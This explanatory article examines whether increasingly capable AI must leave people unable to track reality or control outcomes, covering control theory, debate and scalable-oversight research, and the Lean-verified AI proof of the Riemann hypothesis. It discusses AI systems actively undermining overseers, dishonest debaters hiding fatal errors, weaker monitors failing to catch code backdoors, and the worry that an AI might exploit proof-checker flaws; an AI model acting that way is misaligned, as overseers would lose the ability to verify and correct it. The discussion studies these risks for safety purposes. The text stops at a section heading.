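# Whether people must lose track of reality and choice as AI grows more capable

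## What would be lost, and what "inevitable" means

As artificial intelligence (AI) systems become more capable, people rely on them for more of their beliefs and decisions. Researchers in AI safety and AI governance disagree over whether this must end with people losing track of reality and losing their say over what happens. Capability here means how well an AI system performs tasks, whatever its aims. As of December 2026, the strongest systems often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies.

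The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, says people would need to secure an equilibrium in which AI is ahead of humans in essentially every domain, by a widening margin, and humans still keep effective control over the future. Anyone who calls the loss inevitable denies that these two conditions can last together. That claim is ambiguous, because people could lose several different things, and "inevitable" can mean anything from a logical necessity to a strong hunch.

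### Tracking reality and understanding it

Tracking reality means having accurate beliefs that change when the world changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a driver at a traffic light, who knows that the light is red only if they would also have got the colour right had it been different. Someone who believes that every light is red will be right at many junctions but isn't tracking the colour of the lights.

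Understanding something means grasping why it is so, rather than just knowing from a good authority that it is. Someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides knows the cause, but will probably keep asking questions because they do not yet see how the pull makes the water rise and fall. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and predict how changing one part will affect the others.

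Philosophers disagree about whether one person can give another their understanding by telling them things, and the disagreement matters for AI. Telling a friend that the next train arrives at 4:15 gives them that knowledge, but a teacher who explains how Type II diabetes works may not get students to understand it. Alison Hills argues that this is because understanding is an ability, and abilities are hard or impossible to pass on. Stephen Grimm thinks the difficulty is overstated, since someone who arrives late and says "traffic" has conveyed the reason in a single word. But that word works because the listener already knows how traffic delays people. Most listeners have no comparable background knowledge to help them understand a result at the frontier of physics.

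A reliable AI system could therefore make people's beliefs more accurate than they have ever been without adding much to their understanding. People might not notice the difference. The psychologist Frank Keil finds that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, but are quite wrong.

### Choice and control

Choice means setting one's own goals and influencing whether one reaches them. An AI assistant can interfere with that at several points. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgments that are not authentically their own, or act in ways that do not fit their values. The paper defines values as a person's deeper guiding principles, as opposed to passing preferences.

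Their example is someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. A conversation with an AI assistant might convince this person that the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. Or the person might have the facts right but, under pressure they don't notice, adopt the view that economic needs should override the environment, which doesn't reflect what they care about. Or they might understand the facts and want to protect the forest, but run short of time and ask the assistant to draft their public comment. The draft then misstates their position. An assistant that talks up the forest to someone who sincerely puts jobs first does the same kind of damage.

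Sharma and colleagues built this definition for measurement and used it to estimate how often conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude carry such a risk. Situational disempowerment is a matter of degree. Everyone holds some false beliefs, so everyone has always been slightly disempowered, and the useful comparison is with what people would have believed and done without the assistant. Being empowered in this sense requires neither understanding nor success. A person who accepts a true account of the forest on trust has lost nothing by this standard. Sharma and colleagues also count someone as empowered if they value lasting friendships, read other people accurately and invest in them, but end up with few friends because the others moved away.

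Choice in the fuller sense includes getting results, and for that Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, have a more suitable concept. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be foregone conclusions, so nobody controls the sunrise by wanting it. Control has four requirements:

- **Goal-setting.** A person or group must be able to set goals, and to replace them when they fail or stop being worth pursuing.
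- **A control loop.** They need some way of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and intervening, over and over. A thermostat and heater do this for the temperature of a room.
- **Requisite variety.** This term comes from cybernetics, the study of regulation and feedback, and means enough capacity to cope with whatever the environment brings. A heater that manages a mild winter and fails in a blizzard does not have it.
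- **Aligned sub-goals.** The parts of the arrangement must pursue goals that serve the whole. A delivery company loses control of its deliveries if a driver decides to steal the parcels.

Alignment usually means the degree to which an AI system does what the people it serves want, whether those people are its users, the company that sells it or the public. It bears most directly on the last item in the list. A government with perfectly obedient AI systems could still lack control if its officials no longer knew what was happening or could no longer agree on what they wanted. Chin and colleagues also point out that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, for instance when AI-generated fake evidence swamps the courts. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) takes a related distinction from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, between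 active loss of control, in which an AI system works to undermine the people in charge of it, and passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight for whatever reason. Better alignment directly remedies active loss but may encourage passive loss, since people have less reason to watch a system that behaves well.

Some writers object, with some justification, that humanity never had control and so cannot lose it. Chin and colleagues accept that nobody has absolute control, since goals can always fail and every large undertaking depends on other people. They answer that control always belongs to a particular party, at a particular level. The crew of the *Titanic*, for example, could probably still have reached New York after losing four watertight compartments, but the iceberg opened five.

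### Delegation, experts and harmless losses

Delegation means letting another person or a system decide or act on one's behalf. It is so common that a definition of loss would be useless if it counted all delegation. The managers of a delivery company control its deliveries without steering the trucks. People often gain control of large things by giving up control of small ones. A manager who dictates every step to skilled staff, for example, tends to get worse solutions from them.

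Much the same goes for relying on experts. Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as disempowering in itself. Children defer to parents, and some adults choose to put themselves under another's authority. The researchers see harm when deference leads to distorted beliefs, borrowed values or actions a person would not endorse. They take a similar view of fading skills. Their example is a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but can use GPS to see where they are and go where they want.

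Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by outcomes, so on their account losing star navigation to GPS does no harm until the satellite signal fails. That makes the example a little too easy, because whether the loss was harmless depends on how likely the signal is to fail and whether anyone aboard kept the old skill. It therefore matters whether people can take back decisions they have delegated. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to take decisions back from AI: the AI systems would have to agree to it, people might no longer have the expertise, and removing the systems from every institution that had come to depend on them would be costly and complex. The last two could arise even if no AI system resisted.

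### One person's loss and humanity's

Disempowerment, in its general sense, is the loss of people's ability to command resources or influence outcomes. It can happen to individuals, to nearly everyone, or to the species, and one of these can happen without another. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) distinguishes domination, where AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, from incapacitation, where people lose the capacity to build good lives for themselves. Bales uses a third term, disenfranchisement, only when humans no longer influence how civilisation develops. If a dictator used AI to take power from everyone else, almost every living person would be disempowered, but humanity would not be disenfranchised, because a human would still be making the decisions.

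The reverse is easier to overlook. People might live comfortably, hold accurate beliefs about their own affairs and make free choices from day to day, even though no human sets their civilisation's direction. Even a very large study of individual chatbot conversations might find nothing wrong in such a world. Bales argues that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to acquire immense power, and considers the case for expecting this speculative. That judgment applies to takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power, but not to gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence bit by bit because institutions stop needing them.

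Humanity is an odd candidate for being in control, because it has no central authority and no stated objectives. But Chin and colleagues give one case where it had something like a control loop. People detected that the ozone layer was thinning, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and enforced the bans, and the layer began to recover. A loss of control to AI may be harder to detect, because no single act causes it. Boudreaux worries that each decision to delegate can make sense while millions of them together leave no human really deciding anything. If that is right, the fact that each person delegated sensibly doesn't show that humanity is in control.

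### The argument from superior decisions

AI Impacts, a research project on the long-run effects of AI, keeps a catalogue of arguments that AI threatens humanity's future. One entry, by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, connects capability to loss of control directly. In AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of extinction or something comparably final), the reasoning has five steps:

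1. AI systems will become much more competent than people at making decisions.
2. People will therefore hand most decisions to AI systems, wherever competence matters.
3. AI systems will often be able to take further decisions that nobody gave them, because their skill lets them manipulate situations.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, people will lose control of the future.
5. If people do not control the future, it will be bad by human values.

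A shorter version in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* leaves out the manipulation, so the argument does not depend on AI systems that scheme. It also does not require AI to have better judgment than people. AI could be superior because it is cheaper or faster, and a firm might hand over decisions that AI makes no better than its staff because the staff cost more. The claim that the resulting future would be bad is separate from the rest of the argument. Someone could expect well-aligned AI systems to run things well and still think that people had lost their choice.

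The argument depends mostly on the inference from "AI systems make most decisions" to "people lose control". The main counterargument to this inference is that people already own software that is far better than they are at particular tasks and makes many decisions while carrying out their will, without disempowering them. This seems right as far as it goes, because the number of decisions is a poor measure of control. A navigation program chooses every turn, but the driver still picks the destination. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the program's decisions are low-level.

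But the software in that comparison works towards goals that people have set, and they can tell at a glance whether it succeeded. Both may stop being true once AI systems advise people on which goals to have, or produce work that their owners cannot judge. AI Impacts quotes an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Interviews and trial periods give the child no good way to tell which of the many applicants are honest and which merely interview well. The child's problem is verification, which means checking that a result is correct. Verification can be much easier than producing the result, and how often it is easier matters a great deal here.

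AI Impacts also records a more hopeful reply. Companies are more competent than individuals, yet individuals mostly avoid being overpowered by them, so people could likewise keep track of which AI systems deserve trust and make them compete for users. Cotra's child could hire a second manager to audit the first, which helps if the two fail in different ways. Chin and colleagues doubt that AI systems will fail differently, because a handful of broadly similar models, trained on overlapping data, tend to share blind spots.

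The five-step argument does not establish its conclusion without two more premises, neither of which follows from AI's superior capability alone. The first is that people will let AI set goals as well as choose how to reach them. The second is that people will be unable to check the results or take back control of the decisions.

### Four readings of "inevitable"

People who call the loss inevitable may mean any of four claims, and each needs different evidence. Disproving a strong claim does not disprove the weaker ones.

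On the strongest reading, logic or physics rules out human control once AI is capable enough. One sound counterexample would refute this: a stable arrangement in which a less able party goes on setting goals for a much more able one. Software and expert advisers supply counterexamples for modest differences in ability, so a defender has to claim that the arrangement breaks down somewhere further up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a way to write down what is at issue. Let C_AI(t) stand for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control(t) for the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt what AI does. The gap between them is

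G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

The gap widens whenever capabilities grow faster than the capacity to control them. Neither quantity has an agreed scale, and according to the paper itself, a widening gap does not show that control is inadequate. A proof of inevitability would have to identify a gap size at which control must fail, which this formula does not do.

Time is the closest thing to a physical limit. People need time to make choices that are better than random, and AI may speed up events until they have none, which AI Impacts lists as a separate argument. But AI could also speed up the ways people take part in decisions, and no physical law requires anyone to let an AI system act without waiting for a person's answer. If people can't wait, it is probably because they are competing with a rival.

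That leads to a different claim, that competition forces the loss whatever anyone wants, because those who keep people in charge are at a disadvantage against rivals who do not. The idea is old in the study of technology. A single firm or army may be free to refuse a machine, but if those that refuse tend to lose, the machine spreads anyway. Gardels, in *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that two chief executives, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, want to stop but will do so only if everyone else agrees to. It would be evidence against the claim if organisations that keep people in charge stayed competitive over many years, which might happen because customers prefer them, the law protects them or their decisions turn out better. It would also be evidence against it if rivals agreed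 on restraint and enforced it. The bans that protected the ozone layer show that such agreements are possible, but they covered one family of chemicals, for which industry had substitutes, while delegation to AI is spread across nearly every activity.

A more cautious speaker may mean only that the loss will happen if nobody acts. Russell's position seems closest to this. Russell thinks people might coexist with highly capable AI indefinitely, and even flourish, if safety is built in from the start. The danger is acting too late. At some point before people lose their say, the time left becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the problem of control, and that earlier point is much harder to see. Most of the people Russell talks to believe it has already passed. A successful new law would not refute this version of the claim, which is only about what happens without one. Evidence against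 it would be a loss that stalls under existing laws, markets and habits, for instance because users abandon AI systems that mislead them. Few people who make the claim say which of those existing protections they count as "nobody acting", though they ought to.

Finally, "inevitable" is sometimes an exaggerated way of saying "likely". Evidence can test a probability only if the forecast gives a date and a defined outcome, and even then no single outcome will refute it unless the forecast was close to certainty. The published figures do not help much because they concern catastrophe, and a person could consistently put extinction at 1% and a slow loss of understanding or choice at 80%. AI Impacts reported in 2024 that the median member of several expert groups, including AI researchers and forecasters, often put the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI between 0.4% and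 5%. Russell mentions heads of AI companies who put the chance of extinction at 10 to 50%. AI Impacts adds that none of the expert groups has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. It would be better to measure whether people's part in decisions is shrinking, and how fast, but Moon and Boudreaux (2026) report in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* that no widely accepted measures of that erosion exist. They note that several theories predict a threshold past which people no longer have the skills, institutions or political standing to recover what they gave up. Past such a tipping point, the process would feed itself and settle in a different, lasting state, and without measurements nobody can say how near that point is.

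## Whether people can check work they could not do

The eight-year-old heir in Ajeya Cotra's analogy cannot tell an honest manager from one who only seems honest. People are in the same position with a more capable AI system only if checking its work takes about as much ability as doing it. Two mathematical results, one from cybernetics and one from computer science, are sound but prove less than they seem to. Neither shows that a weaker mind must lose track of a stronger one even when checking is easier than doing the work.

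### The law of requisite variety

Requisite variety, which Chin and colleagues count among the requirements for control, goes back to the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. Ashby's law concerns a regulator that tries to keep some outcome steady while disturbances push it about. In symbols,

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

D stands for the disturbances, R for the regulator's responses and E for the outcomes. H measures the variety of each in bits, and every extra bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities. In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, Ashby (1958) connected the law to Claude Shannon's theorem about how much noise a correction channel can remove.

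Suppose 256 disturbances are equally likely (8 bits) and the regulator has 32 possible responses (5 bits). Under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes, so a given outcome can come from at most 32 disturbances, one for each response. The 256 disturbances therefore lead to at least 256 ÷ 32 = 8 outcomes, which means at least 8 − 5 = 3 bits stay uncontrolled.

When this is applied to AI, the disturbance is whatever a capable system might do, and the response is whatever its overseers can do about it. If the system's options grow from 8 bits to 12 while the overseers' options stay at 5, the uncontrolled remainder grows from 3 bits to 7, or from eight outcomes to 128. More effort from the overseers does not shrink this remainder, because effort is not a variable in the formula.

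But the counting assumes that one response never leads two disturbances to the same outcome, and many ordinary safeguards violate that assumption. Switching off a machine has much the same result whatever the machine was about to do, and a bank that blocks every transfer above a limit need not foresee each fraud. The law also counts all variation equally, whether or not it matters to people. If the eight remaining outcomes are all acceptable to the people concerned, they have lost nothing they care about. People can also reduce D directly. A system that may only answer yes or no gives them one bit at a time, however clever it is. Ashby's law does show that people cannot match a much more capable system move for move, but they would have to do so only if they had let it act freely in a setting where every move matters.

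### A theorem about harm

In computer science, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) argues that nobody can write a procedure that decides, for every program, whether running it will harm people. The proof builds on Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever.

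A perfect harm-checker cannot exist. For any program T, one can build a new program that runs T in isolation and then does something harmful if T finishes. The new program does harm exactly when T stops, so a perfect harm-checker could determine whether T stops, for any T. Turing proved that impossible.

This proof does not depend on how intelligent the program or its checker is. It applies to any general-purpose programming language, including those people use for payroll software, and a superintelligent checker would fail just as a human one would, so the proof cannot show that control gets harder as the gap in ability widens. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people already run billions of programs with no formal guarantee of safety and mostly come to no harm. They reply that nobody should assume the same luck with a superintelligence, which is a fair point but does not depend on computability.

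The theorem also concerns a checker that must give a correct yes or no for *every* program. A checker can instead approve only the programs it can prove safe and reject the rest. It will reject some harmless programs, but it need never approve a harmful one. People can even have the AI system write the proofs, by requiring one with each program and running only the programs whose proofs pass the check.

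Alfonseca and colleagues thought this kind of formal verification was useless here because it worked only for very restricted programs, such as those used in train scheduling. That objection is now weaker. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude, under heavy human supervision, wrote a program called con-leche and a proof that it never accepts an invalid mathematical proof (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The guarantee assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and it doesn't cover compiler bugs, but it establishes this property for one fairly complicated program. A harder objection is that "does no harm to people", unlike "accepts no invalid proof", has no exact definition.

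### Checking a proof line by line

Filling in a large sudoku may take hours, but anyone can confirm a finished grid by reading along the rows, columns and boxes. Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of problems in which a "yes" answer has a certificate, such as the finished grid, that a checker can verify quickly, however long it took to find.

People can check a mathematical proof they could not have found, if someone writes it out in full. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Each step must be an axiom or follow from earlier steps by one of a short list of rules. A simple machine can do the checking, because it looks at the steps one at a time and doesn't have to understand where the argument is going.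 The work of checking grows with the length of the proof, however much ingenuity went into finding it.

Lean is a programming language built for checking mathematical proofs. Its kernel, a small program that people have reason to trust, tests every step, and human experts have vetted its main library, Mathlib. But the kernel can only confirm that a proof establishes the statement somebody typed in. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepts as valid code. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but the code also allows zero, so the typed statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

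A competent reader spots that slip at once. Other slips are harder to find, because a statement can rest on thousands of lines of definitions. One version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib just to state. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the theorem was stated correctly was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it. The only work left for people is to read the statement, and in some cases nobody has done so.

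### Debate before a weaker judge

Most work that matters to people has no formal proof of correctness. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way for a person to judge such work. Two AI systems take opposite sides of a question and make short statements in turn. A human then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that each system will expose the other's errors, so the judge does not have to find them alone.

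In the mathematical case for debate, a judge with limited time who reads a single argument can settle problems in NP. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is a far larger class. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

A board game shows why the opponent helps. Proving that White can force a win might require examining more lines of play than anybody could write down. But if one debater says that White wins and the other denies it, they can play the game, each choosing the strongest move available, and the judge only has to look at the final position. One line of play is enough because each side has an incentive to exploit the other's mistakes.

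Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, imagine a debate about a large software change. An AI reviewer objects that one function returns a wrong value, and the AI programmer defends the function by tracing through it. The reviewer disputes a single step, a call to a library, and the programmer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the live system runs a different version of the library. The human judge can now check the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

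Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a weak image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The result supports the basic idea, though pixels cannot mislead a judge in the ways an argument can.

The PSPACE result assumes perfect play, which in effect gives both debaters unlimited computing power. When Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tried debate with human debaters and judges, they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Suppose an argument has a thousand plausible parts, one of which is false. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is wrong and still not know which part to attack. A guess will usually pick a true part, and the judge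 will side with the dishonest debater. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no fix for it.

One response is to avoid breaking the argument into parts. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols in which an honest debater with realistic computing power can beat a far more powerful dishonest one. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form a person could judge. In the software example, the programmer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such a text can be too long to produce even when a version an AI system could follow is short.

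Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, changes the opponent's task from finding the false claim to estimating probabilities. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into smaller ones, and the estimator, Bob, puts a probability on each. Alice must then pick a probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If she has hidden an error so well that she cannot find it either, Bob can give every smaller claim a low probability, and she cannot reliably show that any of these probabilities is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob, using computing effort comparable to a dishonest Alice's, wins against her on average.

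An honest Alice can count on winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts do not overturn the conclusion. Bob can defeat a correct but unstable argument by being unsure about many of its steps. The protocol therefore errs towards rejecting true claims, which is safer than accepting false ones. But it may not let people keep up with everything AI can discover, because some discoveries may have no stable argument. Nobody knows how many of the questions people care about have one. The proof also assumes that people can reliably judge the smallest claims. The main theorem of an earlier version contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the co-authors later found and repaired.

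### How often weaker overseers succeed

Theorems about perfect or efficient players do not show how well oversight works with actual models. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reviews earlier research and reports that weaker language models can judge stronger ones effectively in some settings, but not once the gap in ability becomes too large. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this by having AI models of unequal ability play four games that stand in for oversight: a debate, the hidden-identity game Mafia, a search for a backdoor in computer code, and a war game. They then fitted curves to show how performance depends on general ability.

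They measured ability in Elo points, the scale that chess players use. On that scale a player who is 400 points behind can expect to score about 9% against the stronger one. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, Engels and colleagues put the overseer's chance of success at:

| Game | Success of the weaker overseer |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

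The rates fall further as the systems under oversight become stronger. They already allow for help from a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. Smaller steps make each check more likely to succeed but require more checks, all of which have to succeed. A chain of ten checks that each succeed 95% of the time succeeds only about 60% of the time.

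The size of the gap matters, and so does the kind of task, since debate did several times better than the other three games. The rates were calculated from curves fitted to games between language models, so they are not the odds that people will keep control of AI. They are still evidence against the common hope that people can rely on each generation of AI to check the next without much loss along the way. Human ability barely changes from year to year, so the gap between people and the best system keeps growing, and a longer chain of checks is needed to cover it.

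### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

Mathematics in 2026 offers the best test so far of whether people can check work they could not do. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that the function's non-trivial zeros all lie on a single line, and gives the tightest possible limit on how irregularly the primes can be distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. The release consisted of a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean source code, with no paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

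People established within a day that it was right. The joint statement in Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through four checks:

- **The statement.** Mathlib already contained the hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the wording long before anyone had a proof.
- **The code.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same raw proof file.
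- **The match.** Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was Mathlib's statement and not some easier relative.
- **The steps.** Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step. Con-leche was one of them.

Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of the independent checkers took less than 28 minutes to check the whole proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

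The people who checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis did not have to be anywhere near able to find it themselves. No mathematician had proved the hypothesis in more than 160 years. Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that five weeks before the announcement, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, thought the problem was still out of AI's reach.

Sutherland and Rubinstein each ran their checks with Anthropic's coding agent, and Claude had written con-leche. A sceptic might reasonably ask how independent a check is when the same company's AI produced the proof and helped to check it. But other people had written several of the checkers without Claude, and anyone can easily rerun the checks with the scripts Rubinstein published.

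In the summer of 2026, people used AI systems, which had become very good at finding bugs, to find flaws in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. Some users began to worry that an AI system might exploit such a flaw instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, had never seen one try this without being told to, but thought the only real fix was a checker that was itself proved correct (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). The AI that exposed the weakness also helped to remove it, which left the check stronger than before. In this case, the two quantities in a formula like G(t), which subtracts people's capacity for control from what AI can do, did not grow separately.

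Six weeks earlier, on 6 October, OpenAI had published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day. A sign error had ruined the argument in one, and the other two relied on the same construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three came with Lean code. Three in 722 is a tiny share, but it counts only the errors that someone found within a day. The withdrawals also show how one undetected mistake can spread to work that builds on it.

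Lean code did not guarantee much by itself either. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript announced a full proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proved only a corollary. Xena notes that OpenAI had never claimed the code proved more, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might easily have thought it did. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are enthusiastic about formal proof, but in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* they warn that a rush to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage.

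### Whether understanding catches up

After the Riemann proof, mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true but not why. Nobody had read all 17 million lines of the proof. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

That certainty is valuable. It meets the test of the driver at the traffic light, because the checkers would have rejected the proof if it had contained a false step. Mathematicians can now build on the hypothesis, and every result they had proved by assuming it is secure. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that it was not a proof, because a proof must be intelligible and give people insight. Many mathematicians do want that from their subject, but "empty" goes too far, because people's beliefs about the primes are better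 founded than they were in October, however "proof" is defined.

People who know that a result is true but cannot follow its proof lack the ability that, on Alison Hills's account, understanding consists of. Someone who follows a proof can adapt the method to a related problem, see which assumptions matter, and tell which question to ask next. Being able to tell what to ask next matters for choice as well as knowledge, because a community that receives true answers but cannot tell which questions are worth asking will have to take its goals from somewhere else, perhaps from the system that supplied the answers.

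The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, write in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI tools let people solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it. Such authors probably cannot explain their results or say what the natural next directions are. So the 2027 conference requires every paper to come with a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work on camera. Authors may use AI to prepare their slides, but they have to give the talk themselves. Under the *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

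STOC is making human understanding a condition of entry, even where a correct result is available without it. This rule may be hard to maintain. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. For 2027 it limited authors to five papers each and expected between 1,200 and 1,600 submissions, perhaps many more without limits. It lists 1,665. Reviewers too are allowed to use language models to support their judgment, but not to replace it. A rule like this also works only while reviewers can tell a good explanation from a merely fluent one, and they may lose that skill if AI does most of the mathematics.

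People have already begun to understand the Riemann proof better. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that passed the same kinds of checks. It was less than a two-hundredth of the original length, so much of the original was unnecessary. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first gave the original's length as over 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke. The real figure was nearer 60,000 pages.

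Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a guide to the proof in the style of ordinary number theory. The second draft, dated two days after the announcement, ran to 265 pages. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen other hypotheses, which it states in classical terms but does not prove, so a reader can follow the outline but must still rely on Lean for the core of the proof. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Zador, who is not a mathematician, says the proof seems to have needed no new kind of mathematics. If so, experts may be able to read it without first learning a new kind.

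People are short of attention, but none of this suggests that they are incapable of understanding the results. The Riemann hypothesis drew a crowd because it was the most famous open problem in mathematics, and few of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts will draw one. Tao has argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for what he calls "proof digestion", the work of explaining a result and finding the right proof of it. That would direct human effort to where it is now scarce. Even so, people will probably understand a shrinking share of what they know to be true, and their say over mathematics will depend on whether they still choose which results to understand.

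### Where there is no mechanical check

Mathematics is a favourable case because people can write down in advance exactly what would count as success. Theoretical physics comes close, since a calculation has a definite answer, but no proof-checking software verifies the steps. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3. Its score was lower at first because several correct answers had been marked wrong against human solutions that turned out to contain mistakes.

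It is partly reassuring that people could recognise their errors once the model's answers had drawn attention to them, because it means checking was again easier than producing. But an answer key can only measure a system that makes more mistakes than the key does. Once the two are about equally reliable, people can no longer tell from a disagreement which is more likely to be wrong, and somebody has to work through the problem again. That requires experts who can still do the calculation, and an employer who will pay for the day it takes while competitors skip it.

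Judgments about what is worth doing have no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which proposal was better in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from chance. Newer models did not close the gap. In Sarah Wang's rerun that November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*), two scored near chance and one below it.

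People have not yet fallen behind AI in this field, which is evidence against the idea that AI overtakes human judgment everywhere at once. The benchmark also shows that it would be hard to notice if they did. Human judges disagree with the labels about a quarter of the time. A model with better judgment than the experts would also disagree with the labels, and its score would make it look worse than it was.

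If people cannot check the work, they might examine the system that produced it. Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, and a complete account would let overseers see whether an answer came from honest reasoning. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team was moving away from that goal and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text was going better, and Anthropic already uses monitors built on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. No equivalent of Lean's kernel exists to check whether these translations are accurate.

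## How relying on AI changes human skill

A person needs to be able to do physics to check an AI system's physics calculation. That ability comes from practice, and people who hand a task to AI practise it less. This may create a loop in which better AI leads people to delegate more and practise less, so their skill fades and delegation becomes more attractive. Eventually, people could be unable to do the task or tell whether the AI did it well.

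Whether the loop runs that far depends on how strong each step is. Two groups of researchers described the loop with equations in 2026, and others have measured parts of it in experiments.

### Two lasting outcomes

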